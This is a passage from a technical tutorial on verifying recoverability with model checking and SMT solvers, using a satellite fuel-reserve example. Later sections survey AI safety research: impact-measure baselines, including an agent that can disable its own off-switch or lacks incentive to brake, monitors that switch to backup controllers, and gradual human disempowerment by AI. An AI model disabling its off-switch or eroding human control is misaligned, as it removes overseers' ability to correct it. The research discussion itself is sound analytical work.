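The path to (3, 2) consists of 18 rounds of drift and repair, followed by three drifts. At (2, 2), just before the last drift, two repairs would still have returned the satellite to the safe set.

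We can work out the depth for any starting reserve R. Only repairs use up reserve, so getting from (0, R) to (d, r) takes R − r repairs. Each of these repairs cancels one drift, and d further drifts must remain uncancelled, which makes R − r + d drifts. Without waits, the path therefore has

2(R − r) + d

steps. Six states lie outside R₃, and the formula gives the depth at which each first appears:

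| State | General depth | R = 20 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 2R − 1 | 39 | 19,999 |
| (2, 1) | 2R | 40 | 20,000 |
| (1, 0) | 2R + 1 | 41 | 20,001 |
| (3, 1) | 2R + 1 | 41 | 20,001 |
| (2, 0) | 2R + 2 | 42 | 20,002 |
| (3, 0) | 2R + 3 | 43 | 20,003 |

For any R of at least 2, the check first fails at depth 2R − 1. A larger reserve makes the satellite last longer, but it also increases the depth needed to find the defect. With a reserve of 10,000, the solver can't find the defect until the formula contains 19,999 copies of the transition rule.

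Benchmarks for verification tools contain similar cases. *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (2026) describes a short loop in which a variable x grows by 2 in each of the first 500 rounds, then stays at 1,000 for the next 500. The error occurs at step 1,000, when a round counter catches up with x, so a stepwise search must go through all 1,000 steps to find it.

One easy precaution is to start the model with almost nothing in reserve. With R = 2, the failure appears after three drifts. But the user must already suspect which quantity runs out, and in a model with hundreds of variables, they may be running the check to find that out.

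### Completeness thresholds

If a check passes at the system's completeness threshold, it also passes at every greater depth. The usual way to find such a threshold is to measure how far apart the system's states can be. Abdulaziz and Berger (2021) compare several of these measures in *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths*. The table lists them from smallest to largest, with values for the reserve example and for a robot that moves between neighbouring squares of a 10 × 10 grid.

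| Measure | Definition | Robot on a grid | Reserve example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | The longest of the shortest paths between two states | 18 | 43 |
| Recurrence diameter | The longest path that visits no state twice | 99 | 43 |
| Traversal diameter | One less than the largest number of different states on one path | 99 | 43 |
| Number of states minus one | | 99 | 83 |

The robot can get from any square to any other in at most 18 steps, but it can also visit all 100 squares without repeating one. In the reserve example, the first three measures are equal because all paths between the same two states have the same length once we remove the waits.

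Each measure can be exponentially larger than the one above it. In an example from Abdulaziz and Berger, an action can set two bits to any combination in one step, so the diameter is 1 and the recurrence diameter is 3. With 20 bits, the diameter would still be 1, but the recurrence diameter would be over a million.

#### Which measure a recoverability check needs

To check ordinary safety, meaning that the system never enters a bad state, it is enough to search as many steps as the diameter, because the shortest path from an initial state to any reachable bad state is no longer than that. Distances from states that are not initial can be ignored.

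The diameter is too small a bound for proving that "the system will eventually reach p". A violation is a path that avoids p forever. In a finite system, such a path must eventually repeat a state, but it may pass through many different states first. To rule out every violation, the unrolling has to be longer than the longest path without repeated states, whose length is called the recurrence diameter.

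Once k is fixed, Rₖ is a fixed set of states, and recoverability means that the system never leaves it. Recoverability is therefore a safety property, not an "eventually" property, even though it is about getting back to S. A violation is a single reachable state outside Rₖ, so the threshold for ordinary safety applies. Testing whether a state lies in Rₖ needs k more copies of the transition rule and a "for all", but neither affects how far from the start a bad state can be. In the reserve example, 43 copies for the way out and 3 for the way back are enough to decide k-step recoverability at every depth.

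Quantifier elimination turns R₃ into the condition d ≤ r (within the range of d and r), so any safety checker, even one that cannot handle quantifiers, can search for a reachable state with d > r.

The diameter is a threshold only for questions about which states the system can reach. Abdulaziz (2021), in *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability*, shows that it fails for questions about cost. In his example, a direct step connects the two states, so the diameter is 1. That step costs 3, but a two-step detour costs 2 in total, so a search that stops at the diameter misses the cheapest route. A modeller who wants to limit the fuel used on the way out should therefore make the fuel part of the state, as the reserve example does.

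#### Why the thresholds are hard to compute

Testing whether a given depth reaches the diameter requires the formula from Biere and colleagues, which has alternating quantifiers. Finding the recurrence diameter does not. The user looks for a path from the start on which all states differ, and increases its length until the solver finds none. For the reserve example, the solver finds such a path with 43 steps but not with 44. The 44-step query has to compare all 990 pairs of its 45 states.

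Both the diameter and the recurrence diameter are hard to compute in the worst case. When a model lists every state and step of a system, exact algorithms for the diameter take more than quadratic time in the number of states, and computing the recurrence diameter is NP-hard. Models usually consist of variables and rules instead, and all known methods may then have to construct the full state space first. Abdulaziz and Berger report that computing the recurrence diameter directly was impractical for most of the planning problems they tried.

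They had more success splitting a system into small parts, computing each part's recurrence diameter, and combining the results into an upper bound for the whole. Their bounds were often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. The parts' ordinary diameters could not be used to compute such a bound. In the reserve example, r alone can go from 20 to 0 in 20 steps and d alone can cross its range in 3, but the whole system has a diameter of 43, because using each unit of reserve takes a drift step as well as a repair step.

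An upper bound may still be far too large to use. The reserve example needs 7 bits, so the crudest bound is 2⁷ − 1 = 127, which a solver could handle, but ten more bits would raise it to 131,071. *OmegaHyper* observes that, for the tools it compares, the amount of computation symbolic checking needs depends on the unrolling depth.

#### Where the thresholds are small

Some systems have tiny diameters even though their runs can be long. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (Konnov, Lazić and colleagues, 2020) describes fault-tolerant algorithms in which many processes exchange messages in lockstep rounds. In one of these, FloodMin, each process repeatedly sends out the smallest value it has seen. Suppose one process holds a 0, all others hold a 1, and f processes will crash. In an unlucky run, the process holding the 0 crashes in each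 of the first f rounds after sending it to just one other process, so it takes f + 1 rounds until all surviving processes hold a 0.

The same final situation can be reached in two rounds. In the first, f − 1 processes receive the 0 and begin to crash together. In the second, all the others receive it. A model that only counts how many processes are in each condition ends in the same state, whatever f is.

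Konnov and colleagues look for the diameter by guessing a number of rounds and using an SMT solver to check whether every reachable state can be reached within that many. For the synchronous algorithms they took from the literature, the diameters ranged from 1 to 8 and did not depend on the number of processes or faults. The queries contain quantifiers, but the solvers handled them surprisingly well. The search is not guaranteed to succeed in general, because some models of this kind have no finite diameter.

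The satellite can burn only one unit of fuel per step, so its losses cannot all happen at once as the crashes can, and the diameter of its state space grows with the fuel reserve.

A regular structure can give a threshold even when the state space is infinite. Mufid, Adzkiya and Abate (2019), in *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions*, study systems in which each event happens a fixed delay after the latest of the events it waits for, as when trains wait for connections. In their example of a small railway network, the timetable settles by the second departure into a pattern that repeats every two departures, with all times shifted by 8 units. A rule about the gap between successive departures therefore needs checking only for the first four gaps. This bound can be worked out from the delays without a search.

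### An inductive invariant in place of the way out

If the check starts from an inductive invariant, such as the range of d and r in the reserve example, the solver can return (3, 2) or one of the other five failures without unrolling the steps that lead to it. Raising the reserve from 20 to 10,000 changes only that number in the formula, so a defect that takes 19,999 steps to develop is no harder to express than one that takes 39.

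The drawback is that the solver may return a state that the system can never reach. Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, describes this as a general weakness of proofs based on a program's structure rather than on running it. Such a proof has to cover every possible execution, and it often covers impossible ones too, especially when the program has loops.

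#### A guarded variant

The robot that leaves its dock by choice could move away only while d was below r. Suppose its designers instead use a simpler guard that allows a move away, the equivalent of a drift, only when the reserve r is at least 3. The robot never gets more than 3 units away, so it should be able to return from anywhere.

If we check this variant with the range of d and r alone, the solver still finds a counterexample, such as (1, 0). To see whether it is real, we can search backward from it:

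- The only other state with a step to (1, 0) is (2, 1), by a repair. A move from (0, 0) is not allowed, because the reserve is below 3.
- The only other state with a step to (2, 1) is (3, 2), again by a repair.
- No other state has a step to (3, 2). A repair would have to start at distance 4, and a move from (2, 2) is not allowed.

The search ends without reaching the start, so (1, 0) is a false counterexample. In the original system, the same search would have continued from (3, 2) to (2, 2) and then back to (0, 20).

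All three states in the chain have less reserve than distance, so the remedy is again to add r ≥ d to the invariant. Three checks then prove that the robot is 3-step recoverable:

1. The start (0, 20) satisfies r ≥ d.
2. Every step preserves r ≥ d. A move away requires r ≥ 3 and ends at a distance of at most 3. A repair lowers both numbers by 1, and a wait changes neither.
3. Every state that satisfies the invariant is in R₃, because d is at most 3 and the reserve is enough for d repairs.

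The added condition removes 6 of the 84 states in the range and leaves the 78 that can return. The proof does not use the number of steps taken so far, so it holds at every depth. It also does not depend on the size of the reserve, as long as the robot starts at the dock.

The proof depends on the guard. If the designers relaxed it to r ≥ 2, the second check would fail on the move from (2, 2) to (3, 2). This time the failure would be real, and a bounded check would again need 39 steps to find it.

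#### Finding the invariant

In this variant, the invariant is the same as R₃ within the range of d and r. The return set Rₖ is often a good first candidate for the invariant, because it makes the third check trivial. If a step leads out of Rₖ, the solver returns that step. In the original reserve example, it would be a drift from (0, 0), (1, 1) or (2, 2), which are exactly the steps at which the satellite becomes unable to return. This is more useful to an engineer than a 39-step path with 38 harmless steps. The candidate can still fail for a system with no defect if a step leads out of Rₖ from an unreachable state, and the user then has to add further conditions. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* also recommends using counterexamples to guide the choice of new invariants.

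Tools can search for invariants automatically, but the results are hard to predict. In *Infinite State Model Checking by Learning Transitive Relations*, Frohn and Giesl (2025) tested a system with two counters, x and y, that rise together and later fall together. An error occurs if x returns to 0 or below while y is still positive. The invariant x = y, which a person would see immediately, rules this out. Six established techniques, including Z3's default method, failed to prove the system safe when its starting condition was written as x = 0 and y = 0. All six succeeded when the condition was written as x = y, but failed again when it was written as x = y and y = 0, which describes the same starting values as the first version.

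The invariant relating d and r in the guarded variant is of the same simple kind. A tool's failure to find such an invariant is therefore poor evidence of a defect in the system, and rewriting the initial condition may be worth trying.

### Loop acceleration

Most of the 39 steps to (3, 2) repeat the same two steps. Loop acceleration replaces any number of repetitions with a single step, so a long path becomes short.

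Frohn and Giesl (2024), in *Integrating Loop Acceleration into Bounded Model Checking*, built loop acceleration into a bounded model checker. In their example, each time the variable x counts up to 100, it returns to 0 and the variable y goes up by 1. The error occurs when y reaches 100. Ordinary bounded model checking has to unroll the transition rule 10,100 times to find the error, while their method needs 7 unrollings.

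The shortcut for the inner loop, in which x goes up by 1 while it is below 100, comes from three observations:

1. After m repetitions, x has become x + m.
2. The last repetition starts at x + m − 1, which must be below 100, so x + m ≤ 100.
3. Since x only rises, it was below 100 before every earlier repetition as well.

The result is a new transition, m > 0 ∧ x + m ≤ 100 ∧ x′ = x + m ∧ y′ = y, where the solver chooses m. The method then compresses the outer loop in the same way, with this transition as one of the loop's steps.

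The third observation is essential because, as *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) explains, a shortcut is valid only if a condition that holds for the last repetition also holds for all the earlier ones. Suppose the satellite's thrusters jammed whenever the reserve was exactly 10. A shortcut that tested only the first and last repetitions would jump from 20 to 2 and miss that the real satellite gets stuck at 10.

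#### The reserve example with shortcuts

One round of drift and repair needs d < 3 and r > 0, and lowers r by 1. For m rounds, the shortcut is

m > 0 ∧ d < 3 ∧ m ≤ r ∧ d′ = d ∧ r′ = r − m

With m = 18, this leads from (0, 20) to (0, 2) in one step, and three drifts then lead to (3, 2). The failure now appears at depth 4 instead of 39. With a reserve of 10,000, the solver sets m = 9,998 and the depth is still 4. If an algorithm has to explore a round before it can compress it, it needs two more steps.

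We can also compress repeated drifts with the shortcut m > 0 ∧ d + m ≤ 3 ∧ d′ = d + m ∧ r′ = r. Every reachable state is then at most two steps from the start, one for the rounds and one for the drifts. The diameter, counted from the start, falls from 43 to 2 and stays at 2 for any larger reserve.

In the guarded variant, a third shortcut for repeated repairs lets the system get to every reachable state within three steps. If the check passes at depth 3, that would then prove recovery at every depth, without anyone having to think of the condition r ≥ d.

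The shortcuts should be used only on the way out. If they were also used on the way back, three repairs would count as one step, and a check with k = 1 would wrongly accept (3, 20).

#### Shortcuts for finding errors and shortcuts for proofs

A shortcut may cover fewer moves than the real loop allows, or more. The 2024 method uses only shortcuts that correspond to real sequences of steps, so any failure it finds is real. The 2025 method, which Frohn and Giesl designed for proofs, also accepts shortcuts that include moves the loop cannot make. If no error is reachable with these extra moves, none is reachable without them. If an error is reachable, the method replaces these shortcuts with ones that include only real moves and checks whether the path still leads to the error.

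The 2025 method keeps adding shortcuts until a fixed number of steps covers all reachable states. A counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 has an infinite diameter, since reaching the value x takes x steps. After the method adds the step x′ = x + m, the diameter is 1. The method also stops the solver from using the same shortcut twice in a row, or going through a loop step by step when a shortcut would do. The search is complete once these rules leave no path to extend. For the two counters on which six other techniques failed, the search finished at the third unrolling.

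On problems from a 2023 solver competition, the tool LoAT found many more errors with the 2024 method than without acceleration. The method's paths to an error were never longer than those of plain bounded model checking and were sometimes orders of magnitude shorter. It was not competitive at proving systems safe, although it proved a few safe that no other tool in the comparison could.

Both methods require an error condition without quantifiers, so to check recoverability, the user must first reduce "outside Rₖ" to a condition such as d > r. Either method may run forever on a system without errors.

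If each round loses a fixed amount, the shortcut is linear. If each round uses y units, where y is a variable, the shortcut contains r′ = r − m · y, and the solver has to handle multiplication between integer variables. If an error doubles every round, m rounds multiply it by 2ᵐ, and LoAT discards the shortcut because it is not polynomial. The user then has to unroll the loop or find an invariant.

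*Accelerating Loops with Arrays* (2026) extends acceleration to loops that read and write arrays. On one set of 201 problems, LoAT solved 25 with the new technique and 2 without it. On another set of the same size, it solved 129 with the technique and 65 without it. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2026) applies acceleration to games with infinitely many states, which are the natural model when an operator has to return the system to the safe set against an environment that also makes moves.

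## Irreversible drift that the safe set or the model leaves out

The guarded robot passes the check at every depth because it always keeps enough reserve to get back to its dock, but it can still use up the whole reserve. Seventeen rounds of moving one unit away and returning take it from (0, 20) to (0, 3). The guard then lets it move three units away, since r is still 3, and three steps back bring it to (0, 0). The proof was correct because this state is in the safe set S, which requires only d = 0, but the robot will stay there forever because it has no reserve left to leave with.

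Suppose the designers add r ≥ 3 to S, so that a docked robot can still go out. Returning from distance d uses d units and must leave 3, so the robot now needs r ≥ d + 3. With k = 3, the check first fails at (3, 5), which the robot reaches in 33 steps (15 rounds, then three moves away from the dock). Three steps back would take it to (0, 2), one unit short of the required 3.

A stricter guard makes the check pass again. If the robot may move away only when r ≥ d + 4, it can always return with at least 3 units. But this guard doesn't let it leave from (0, 3), so it eventually gets stuck at its dock with 3 units it may not use. No guard can prevent this, since every trip uses reserve and nothing restores it. The designers have to add a way to recharge or accept that the robot has a limited life.

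A check can pass despite a permanent loss for four reasons. The safe set may omit the quantity that runs out, or the model may omit it. The safe set may be defined relative to a reference point that moves as the system changes. Finally, there may be a path back to the safe set that nobody will take.

### A quantity missing from the safe set

To find such a quantity, the user can use the solver to test each variable for a step that increases it. For the reserve, a search for a step with r′ > r returns "unsat", while a search for a step with r′ < r succeeds, so the robot can use the reserve but never restore it. The user then looks at whether S limits r. The original S does not, so the check does not protect the reserve.

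Testing one variable at a time can miss an irreversible loss in a combination of variables. If the robot carries q spare canisters that each add 5 units to the reserve r, then r can rise, but no step can increase r + 5q. To find such combinations, the user chooses a template, such as a·d + b·r, and looks for coefficients a and b for which no step increases the total.

In the original reserve example, a drift changes this total by a, a repair changes it by −a − b, and a wait doesn't change it. The total never rises if a ≤ 0 and a + b ≥ 0. Two totals that meet these conditions are r and r − d, and every other one is a sum of non-negative multiples of these two. The reserve that would remain after a return is r − d, so the satellite cannot return exactly when r − d is below 0. The search finds this quantity even though the query contains no condition about returning.

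The search also finds harmless quantities, such as the time left before a deadline, so someone has to decide which losses matter. It misses quantities that don't fit the template. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) mentions a proposal by Rahaman and colleagues to learn an "arrow of time", a directed measure of which states a system can still reach. The proposal relies on the intuition that irreversible actions tend to leave the environment more disorderly. A learned measure could suggest candidate quantities of any form, and the solver could then test whether any step in the model increases them.

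### A slow variable missing from the model

A query cannot detect a loss that the model omits, and rounding is one way to omit it. Suppose a battery loses 0.4% of its original capacity with each charge, and the model rounds capacity to the nearest whole percentage after each one. Each time, 99.6% is rounded back to 100%, so the modeled capacity is still 100% after 200 charges, when the real battery is down to 20%.

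One way to test whether rounding hides a loss is to rerun the check with finer units and see whether the result changes. Another is to round every loss up, so that rounding can't hide it. This may cause false alarms, because the model's battery then loses 1% per charge and is empty after 100 charges, when the real one still has 60%.

If the designers know only an upper limit on the loss, they can add a running total to the state and limit that. For example, if each docking wears the robot's charging contacts by at most 0.1 mm and the contacts fail after 5 mm of wear, a variable c can count dockings, and S can require c ≤ 50. The check will fail unless the model includes a step that replaces the contacts and resets c to 0. The designers then have to decide who replaces the contacts and when.

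Only data from the real system can reveal a loss that nobody has thought of. Engineers can compare long recordings with the model's predictions and look for a gap that keeps growing in one direction. Short recordings can miss slow losses. If capacity measurements can be wrong by 2%, a loss of 0.4% per charge stands out after six charges, but a loss of 0.01% per charge takes more than 200.

### Whether a world model can be accurate enough

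Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that a model of the physical world can support a formal guarantee. They argue that proofs apply to symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. A proof about a Mars lander's software can rule out certain program errors, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. Even with perfect rules, engineers would need detailed measurements of the starting state. Their main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. They say that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. They expect guarantees only about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

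Defenders reply that a model doesn't have to be precise to be sound. It only has to include everything the real system might do, and it can include more. If a machine is safe below 50 degrees, a model that shows its temperature can't exceed 50 degrees is good enough, even if it can't predict the exact value. They propose rejecting the virus if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, though this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. They add a monitor that compares the running system with the model and switches to a backup controller if the two diverge. In one such design, the proof only has to show that the backup controller could still recover the system throughout a short period.

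Recoverability makes soundness harder than this reply suggests. Extra behaviours in the model are harmless on the way out, where they only add states to test, but on the way back they can make the check miss a failure, because the solver may choose a step the real system cannot take. Suppose each repair uses either 1 or 2 units of reserve, and the designers don't know which. If the model allows both, the solver will choose 1 each time and accept (3, 4), although three repairs might need 6 units. The user therefore needs one transition rule for the way out, containing every step that might happen, and another for the way back, containing only steps certain to work.

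The defenders' reply is strongest for engineered systems with a few well-understood variables, where engineers can set cautious limits. It is weaker when a variable has been omitted, because nobody can set a limit on something they haven't thought of, and a monitor detects a loss only if it affects something the monitor measures. The defenders consider the approach less suitable when the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out.

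### A reference point that moves

Ratcheting can occur when designers define safety by comparison with a recent state. For example, if the rule is that no step may use more than 1 unit of reserve, the robot can go from r = 20 to r = 0 without breaking it, because each step is compared only with the reserve left by the step before.

To test for it, the user stores the starting values in variables that no step changes and rewrites the rule to compare against them. If the check now fails, the earlier pass depended on the moving reference.

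Research on side effects, the unintended changes an AI agent makes while doing a task, has examined this choice of reference. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the current state is from a baseline. They compare three baselines, including stepwise inaction, which comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

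| Baseline | The current state is compared with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at the start | The agent prevents changes that it did not cause. In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. |
| Inaction | The state that would exist now if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own work. It earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt, then puts the vase back to break. |
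| Stepwise inaction | The state that would exist now if the agent had skipped its last action | Delayed effects become part of the baseline. |

An example of the last problem is an agent putting a vase on the belt. The vase is still whole after that step, and by the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted at that point. Turner and colleagues calculate the error for an agent that can disable its own off-switch. Comparing one step ahead gives a penalty of 1, while comparing with an actual shutdown gives 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later reward relative to the one before. With γ = 0.996, as in their experiments, the second penalty is 250.

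A rollout can reveal delayed damage by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps. For example, a vase may break in the rollout from the current state but stay whole in the rollout from the baseline state.

Even with rollouts, an agent can have no incentive to prevent harm it has already set in motion. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), describes a car that has to drive along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian. When the car accelerates, a rollout predicts the collision and the agent receives a penalty, which stays the same whether or not the car later stops. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to brake. Stuart Armstrong replied that this makes the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent, since the agent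 treats the collision as something to avoid before accelerating but not afterwards.

The baseline in which the agent never acted avoids this because, as *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out, it does not depend on the agent's actions. Vika favours combining it with a reward for every state in which the task remains done, so that the agent has no reason to put the vase back. In a solver, the user can encode this baseline as a second copy of the system that runs alongside the first and always waits. Vika also suggests a compromise that restarts the baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. If rewards are frequent, that could bring ratcheting back, since each restart makes the losses so far part of the new baseline.

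Lindner and colleagues consider the choice of baseline unsolved. Doing nothing can be unsafe, since a car with no driver will crash, and no existing baseline prevents harmful undoing while allowing useful undoing, such as closing a door after going through it.

#### Keeping earlier options open

Another way to detect ratcheting is to compare what the system can do now against what it could do at the start. Krakovna and colleagues measure relative reachability, the average reduction, over all states, in how easily the agent can reach them. In the simplest version, each state is either reachable or not, and the measure is the share of states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach now.

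The guarded robot can reach 78 states from (0, 20), but from (0, 0) it can reach only the state it is in. No step on the 40-step route between them removes more than 3 reachable states, so a rule that allows each step to remove up to 3 would accept the whole route. Comparing the end of the route with the start would show that the robot has lost 77 of its 78 reachable states. A penalty is less vulnerable to this gradual loss than a pass-or-fail rule, because small penalties add up over a run.

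The comparison should cover which states remain, not just how many. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, the number of available options could stay the same even though the sushi was gone.

Requiring every earlier state to remain reachable would be too strict, because some tasks require irreversible changes. Once the robot takes even one step from its dock, it can never again be docked with 20 units. The user can choose a few goals and run a k-step check for each, with the goal in place of S. For the guarded robot, one goal could be d = 3, the far end of its working area. With k = 3, this check first fails at (0, 2), after 36 steps. It therefore detects the loss of the reserve, even though the goal constrains only d.

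A few goals may be enough to detect many losses, because different goals often need the same things. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to steer an agent away from side effects that nobody had specified. But the agent may not need some of the options that matter to people. In the comments on Vika's post, Alex Turner gave the example of a vase on the other side of the planet, whose loss would not affect what the agent could achieve. The goals therefore need to include things that people want to be able to do.

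### A way back that nobody will take

Recoverability requires only that a path back to the safe set exists. Suppose every step back to the dock would close the warehouse for a day, and the managers never agree to a closure. The check still passes because the model includes those steps, even though no one will take them.

The user can test for this by deleting the steps that the people in charge would refuse and running the check again. If it fails, the earlier pass depended on those steps. If people would accept only a limited loss, the user can add a running total of losses during the return to the model and require it to stay below a limit. For example, if the managers accept at most two days of closure per return, the robot can no longer return from distance 3. Krakovna and colleagues note a similar gap in their own measure, which can account for the time needed to reach a state but not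 for any reward the agent gives up on the way.

The limit itself may change. If the warehouse takes on more orders each year, a closure that was acceptable at first may become unacceptable, even though the robot and its dock have not changed. A model with a fixed limit would leave this out, so the cost of closing has to be a variable that grows.

### Gradual loss of human control

All four causes affect one of the largest losses anyone might want to check for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until the loss is irreversible, without a sudden leap in capability or an openly hostile system. As AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, institutions would depend less on people and gradually stop serving them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a different account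 by Kasirzadeh (2025), in which smaller harms from manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights accumulate and gradually weaken society until it collapses.

The most direct approach would be to let S contain the states in which people control their institutions, and to require that the system can always return to S. The first difficulty is defining control. A measurable stand-in, such as the share of income that people earn from work, could stay high while their influence over decisions declined.

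The second is the transition rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws one route as a flowchart, in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces human workers and leaves people unable to afford basic needs. The flowchart provides states and arrows, but a check also requires a rule for which steps back are possible from each state. Those steps depend on how people behave, and defenders of guaranteed safe AI consider human behavior the area least suited to formal models.

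The reference point can also move. According to a comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a stepwise comparison misses delayed effects of an agent's actions, including its influence on humans. If people gradually come to see some dependence on AI as normal, a standard based on their current views will shift as well. A country might also remain able to do without its AI systems long after its government and businesses have become unwilling to give them up.

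Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes the risks worse. They leave out opposition, political conflict and reversals, which have often changed the course of earlier technologies. People also act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will collapse can cause the collapse by withdrawing their money. Expectations about AI could therefore provoke resistance before the predicted loss occurs.

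In terms of the check, Jedlička's objection is that the accounts omit steps back to S, so a model based on them would raise false alarms. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and let people revolt successfully in any state of the model. Every state can then return to S, and the check passes whatever AI does. The result would depend on whether resistance still works after a long period of dependence, which is the point in dispute and which a solver can't settle.

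This kind of check is more realistic for a single institution. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans and wants at least five doctors who can read them unaided. Doctors may leave one at a time, and training a new one requires at least one who already has the skill. The hospital can go from one skilled doctor back to five in four training steps, but it cannot recover once it has none. If it starts with five, the check with k = 4 fails because all five may leave. A rule that keeps at least one skilled doctor on staff makes the check pass, although the hospital must still be willing to pay for the training.

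## Telling a slow recovery from an impossible one

When a check fails, the solver gives a state from which the system can't return to S within k steps, but its answer doesn't show whether more steps would be enough. With k = 2, that state could be (3, 20), from which three repairs bring the satellite back, or (1, 0), from which it can never return.

A second run with k = 3 shows that (3, 20) was only slow to recover. The run doesn't prove that (1, 0) can never recover, although that state fails at every value of k. To rule out a return in more steps, the user needs a test that covers all larger values of k at once.

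### When the return set stops growing

Each return set contains the one before it, so raising k can only add states. If one increase adds no states, no later increase will add any. To prove this, let Pre(X) be the set of states with a step into X, and suppose Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ. Then

Rₖ₊₂ = S ∪ Pre(Rₖ₊₁) = S ∪ Pre(Rₖ) = Rₖ₊₁

and the same argument applies to every later set. A state outside Rₖ is therefore outside all return sets, so no path of any length leads from it to S.

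To run this test, the user asks the solver for a state outside Rₖ with a step into Rₖ:

T(s, s′) ∧ Rₖ(s′) ∧ ¬Rₖ(s)

If the query is satisfiable, s can return in k + 1 steps but no fewer, and a larger k may help. If it is unsatisfiable, Rₖ has stopped growing. The query needs only one copy of the transition rule if the user has a quantifier-free condition for Rₖ, for example from quantifier elimination. Otherwise, ¬Rₖ(s) reintroduces the "for all" of the negated check.

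The fragment below tests R₃ in the reserve example. It reuses the function `step` from the earlier SMT-LIB fragment.

```
(define-fun back3 ((d Int) (r Int)) Bool
  (and (<= 0 d 3) (<= d r)))
(declare-const d Int) (declare-const r Int)
(declare-const e Int) (declare-const q Int)
(assert (and (<= 0 d 3) (<= 0 r)))
(assert (and (step d r e q) (back3 e q) (not (back3 d r))))
(check-sat)
```

The solver should return "unsat", because no action raises r − d and so no step leads from a state with d > r to one with d ≤ r. With R₂ in place of R₃, the solver can return (3, 3), from which a repair leads to (2, 2). The sets therefore stop growing at k = 3, so (1, 0) can never return to the safe set. The fragment sets no upper limit on r, so the result holds for a reserve of any size.

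A user who has run the counterexample-guided loop can replace Rₖ with the saved exclusions. Together with S, these exclusions describe a set U of states that can return to S. Any path from outside U to S must enter U at some step, so if no state outside U has a step into U, no state outside U can ever return. If the solver finds such a step, the state it starts from can also return, and the user can enlarge U to include it.

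The states outside the final return set form a trap, a set with no safe states and no steps leading out. The user can also propose a trap directly, without computing return sets, and check these two properties with quantifier-free queries. For the satellite, the condition d > r defines a trap, because d = 0 would require a negative reserve and no step leads from d > r to d ≤ r.

Ordinary safety checkers use the same stopping test. The method in *Backward Reachability of Array-based Systems by SMT solving* (2010) starts from the error states and adds predecessors until the set contains an initial state or stops growing. A recoverability check starts from the safe set S instead.

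In a finite system, the set must eventually stop growing, because each increase in k adds at least one state until then. In an infinite system, the set may grow forever, as it does for the unlimited counter, even though every value of the counter can return to 0. Continued growth is therefore not evidence that a state can never recover.

### An algorithm for the minimal return bound

Özkan and Würdemann combine the growth test with a test of whether the return set already covers the states that matter. Starting from k = 0, their algorithm repeats three steps:

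1. If every reachable BAD state is in Rₖ, return k. This is k_min, because every smaller value has failed.
2. Otherwise, compute Rₖ₊₁. If it equals Rₖ, report that no return bound exists.
3. Otherwise, raise k by 1 and go back to step 1.

The sets may be infinite, so the algorithm stores only the smallest states of each. In the supply chain, for instance, the state with one product in the warehouse and one in each store describes the whole safe set, since any larger stock is also safe. The algorithm also tests only the smallest reachable states, because if a state can return to the safe set, any larger state can return in the same number of steps.

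The algorithm always finishes with a correct answer under these conditions:

- The system is strongly well-structured, so a larger state can match any step of a smaller one in a single step.
- S is upward-closed. BAD is downward-closed, meaning that any state smaller than a BAD state is also BAD, and a program can decide whether a given state is BAD.
- A program can compute the smallest states with a step into a given upward-closed set.
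- The user supplies the smallest states in the upward closure of the reachable set.

The first two conditions ensure that the return sets stop growing, a result that also appears as a lemma in *Stochastic well-structured transition systems* (2025). The growth test finds the k at which they stop.

If a larger state needed several steps to match one step of a smaller state, it could take longer to return, and testing only the smallest states would no longer be enough. Özkan and Würdemann conjecture that both resilience problems are undecidable for such systems in general.

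Many safe sets, such as "at most five requests are waiting", are instead downward-closed. Özkan proves that the bounded problem is still decidable for strongly well-structured systems with such a safe set if two further conditions hold. Any state smaller than a reachable state must also be reachable, and from every state the system must be able to drop to the smallest states below it within a fixed number of steps. The unlimited counter meets the first condition but not the second, since it needs x steps to get from x to 0. If it could also reset to 0 in one step, it would meet both, and k_min would be 1.

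### The supply chain, from 17 steps to 6

A simple argument shows that the supply chain can be restocked in 17 steps, whatever the stock is. The company produces and transports six products, loses three to accidents, and ships one to each of the two stores, which leaves one in the warehouse. This takes six productions, six transports, three accidents and two shipments, or 17 steps in total.

Özkan and Würdemann's algorithm starts from the ten smallest stock levels that can follow a purchase or an accident to find the smallest bound. Among states that can follow a purchase or an accident, the table lists the smallest stock levels that join the return set at each k. Each triple gives the stock in the warehouse, store 1 and store 2. The production site is empty in all of these states.

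| k | Stock levels added | A way back |
|---|---|---|
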